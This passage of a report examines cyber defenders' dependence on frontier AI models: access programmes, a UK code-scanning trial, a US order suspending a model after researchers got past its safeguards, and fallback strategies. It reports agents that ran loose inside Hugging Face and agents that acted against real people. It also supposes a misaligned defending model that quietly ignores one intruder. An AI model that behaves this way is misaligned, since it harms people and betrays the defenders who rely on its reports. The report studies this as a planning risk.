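OpenAI's programme developed similarly. *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes ordinary access, less restricted access for verified defenders, and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group. In August 2026 OpenAI added two levels of access, Blue and Red, to Daybreak, its set of security products. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the aim is to equip trusted defenders before attackers use offensive AI at scale.

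The table gives the terms of both programmes in late 2026.

| Level | Who can apply | What approved users can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigate incidents, analyse malware and confirm flaws | Proof of identity and secure logins |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Develop exploits and carry out authorised attacks | Background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of the team's work |
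| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Test critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Do defensive work with fewer refusals, mostly on older models | Review of identity and intended use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Use the newest general models with fewer refusals, and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Separate approval, with a further one for GPT-6 Cyber |

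Even approved defenders don't always get full use of frontier models. Those with only Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and earlier models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. A small security team may therefore have to use an older model for work that the newest one refuses.

Most of the human checks in these programmes are on the customer. Anthropic normally requires customers to let it keep their data, and its staff can review requests that its automatic filters flag. In-house red teams, which attack their own organisation to test it, must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. OpenAI reviews every application, and an administrator must then switch on the extra access. These measures help keep attackers out, but they don't help the defender judge whether to trust the model.

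Anthropic's terms require a security firm that uses Claude to provide a managed service to have its staff review the work before the customer receives it. OpenAI's Daybreak software prepares patches for human review. An organisation that uses either company's models on its own network still has to decide how much of their work to check.

### The UK government trial

The British government published the results of its own trial on 12 June 2026. For a month, teams from nine government organisations met weekly to search the government's public code with frontier models. Specialists from AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre worked with the teams. The government gave the teams access to the models and let them build their own tools.

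The teams reported 407 findings, some of which were already known and protected against in other ways. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. One serious flaw was in an automated task attached to a government code project. If an outsider posted a specially written comment on a proposed change, the automation would run part of it as a command. The outsider might then have stolen the secret keys that the automation used. Staff fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

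The teams organised their searches differently. One passed each project through six AI stages, with later stages challenging earlier ones, and then had a person check every line and confirm that the flaw was exposed. Another ran conventional scanners first and used models to investigate the results. According to the government, all the teams kept a human expert involved "on anything that mattered".

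The trial is good evidence that defenders can get useful work from frontier models without handing over control, but weaker evidence that they need those models. The government concluded that "the model matters less than how it's used", since many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well when the surrounding system is good. It didn't report how many of the 407 findings a cheaper model would have missed.

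Public code was also an easy place to start, because sending it to an AI company revealed little. The government plans a second phase that will include private code. According to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, the National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider their legal and security obligations before sending such code to an outside provider. The centre also recommends running the AI in an isolated environment with only the permissions it needs.

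One department wrote its methods into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude. Work like this could tie a department to one supplier, but instructions in plain English should be fairly easy to adapt to another model. The department could make this easier by testing its instructions on a second model from the start.

### The June 2026 export directive

On the day Britain published its results, the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the strongest models in the world. Anthropic had released them three days earlier, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but only Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, was available to the public.

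Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. KIRO 7 (2026) called the order the US government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

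The order didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later learned that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down, but if its tests were sound, the order did little to keep these particular abilities from attackers.

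On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's other partners, including those abroad, had to wait while Anthropic negotiated wider access to Mythos 5.

Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the technique had only unlocked routine defensive work, so blocking it took some useful help away from defenders.

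Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, and faster warnings about ways to bypass their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would take into account whether weaker tools can already do the same thing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce.

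The withdrawal showed how suddenly a defender can lose a model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies which had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no remedy under their contracts. The order applied to Anthropic as the supplier, so customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access too, and having a second cloud provider did not help.

The episode is a weaker test of whether defenders become unable to give up a model, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and older Claude models were still running. Three days was too short for staff to forget how to work without it. Losing a model after three years of use might be much harder.

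How hard it is to do without a frontier model also depends on the job. A company that loses the model searching its code keeps the patches it has already made and can resume the search later, but if it loses the model reading its alerts, nobody may be reading them that night. Defenders are therefore likely to depend most on frontier models for continuous monitoring and response, where people also find it hardest to check the model's work.

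Suppliers can also push customers towards a new model by retiring an old one. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and tells customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. A defender who has spent months learning when to rely on the old model will then have to learn this again for a stronger one.

### Refusals, cost and other suppliers

Some developer practices drive defenders away from frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Part of this is deliberate, as Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

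Approval for less restricted access can reduce refusals. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Claude refused a request and Anthropic approved him for less restricted work a few days after he applied. A wait of a few days is acceptable for planned research but too long in an emergency. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face could run commands inside the company for about 46 hours, so an organisation that applied only after noticing such an attack might not get an answer until it was over. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still meet refusals, so a defender needs another model ready, as Hugging Face did.

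Cost is another obstacle, mainly for continuous use. Nine British government organisations could search their public code for £13,000, but Withers's argument about the cost of covering everything applies more strongly to a company that wants a frontier model to examine every change and alert all year.

Defenders can avoid the restricted models by using AISLE, whose flaw-finding system isn't tied to one developer's models, so they don't have to wait for an invitation from Anthropic. Cheap models perform well enough to make this a serious alternative for much ordinary code. It looks less adequate for the hardest targets, such as the Windows kernel, where GPT-6 Sol found far more flaws than any open-weight model did. Customers who switch would also depend on AISLE, although AISLE can cope more easily with the loss of any one model.

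Open-weight models reduce defenders' dependence on suppliers but don't end it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Most organisations would have to rent them, and the rental company could cut off access. Governments could also restrict the models. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Hugging Face argued publicly that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Several members have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell computing or hosting for open models, but the June withdrawal was a good recent example of the risk.

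### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries prepare to lose access instead of trying to build frontier models of their own, which they think is out of reach for nearly all. Their strategy has several layers:

- **Agreements on access.** Governments should negotiate advance warning, published criteria and exemptions for allies before the next restriction.
- **Computers under national control.** A country can run licensed or open-weight models for its most sensitive work. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and suggest that small countries share it.
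- **Stored open-weight models.** Organisations should keep copies of the weights and enough hardware to run them, because a download site or hosting service can close.
- **People and basic security.** A country needs staff who can test and operate models, and should keep paying for patching, monitoring and good control of passwords. For a country with little money, they think these basics buy more protection today than training a model would.

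They recommend that an individual organisation use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries that produce frontier models, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback that it regularly practises switching to. A sudden loss of access to the suppliers' models would then leave the organisation with a weaker defence instead of none.

The advice about different countries matters because two American suppliers may not be independent. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In practice the other producer is China, so a British hospital following the advice would have to decide whether it could accept a Chinese model. The hospital could reduce the political risk by running an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines, but it would still have to consider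 hidden backdoors.

One could reasonably object to planning around one incident, since June 2026 may prove an aberration and open-weight models may become good enough that export controls hardly matter. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse powers they have demonstrated, and that a country could suffer harm while it waited for controls to fail. Their case doesn't depend on another order being likely, because practising with a fallback is a small burden compared with losing a hospital's monitoring for nearly three weeks.

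### Dependence on a supplier and on a misaligned model

Most writing about dependence on frontier AI, including Woodward and Rogoyski's, is about the risk that a supplier or government will take a model away. A model that stays available may also work against the defender who depends on it. These two risks need different precautions, as the table shows.

| Precaution | If the supplier withdraws the model | If the model is misaligned |
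|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Helps, if the guarantee holds | No help, and may encourage heavier reliance |
| A second supplier | Helps, unless one order covers both | Helps, if the second model doesn't share the problem |
| A stored open-weight model | Helps, if the hardware is ready | Helps only if there is better reason to trust that model |
| Narrow permissions and checks on output | No help | Limits the damage |
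| Security controls that work without AI | Helps | Helps |

Woodward and Rogoyski come closest to addressing the second danger in their discussion of the Hugging Face intrusion. They object to saying that the models went rogue, because this draws attention away from the people who removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They want organisations to contain AI agents with limited passwords, divided networks and monitoring to detect a runaway program. These measures would help whatever caused the agent's behaviour. But a model needs access to the network it defends, so containment can't be as strict for a defender as for a test.

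Anthropic's customers knew on 12 June that Fable 5 had been withdrawn and could start looking for a replacement. Misalignment could be harder to notice. A misaligned model might continue to report real flaws and sort most alerts correctly while ignoring one intruder, so its owner would have no reason to switch.

Differential access could make this danger worse because it gives the newest models, which people have had the least time to study, to the organisations whose failure would do the most harm. That may still be the right choice if the models find flaws that attackers would otherwise use, but it makes independent checks most important for the organisations that get access first.

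Defenders may also need to drop a model on their own initiative. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in its tests had acted against real people. Most of those agents ran on Mythos 5, which Glasswing's partners were using at the time. A partner that wanted to suspend the model after reading the incident report would have needed much the same fallback as one that lost access because of an export order. Organisations that practise switching away from a model should also practise doing so while it is still running, which means cancelling its passwords, removing its permissions and having something else recheck the alerts it dismissed.
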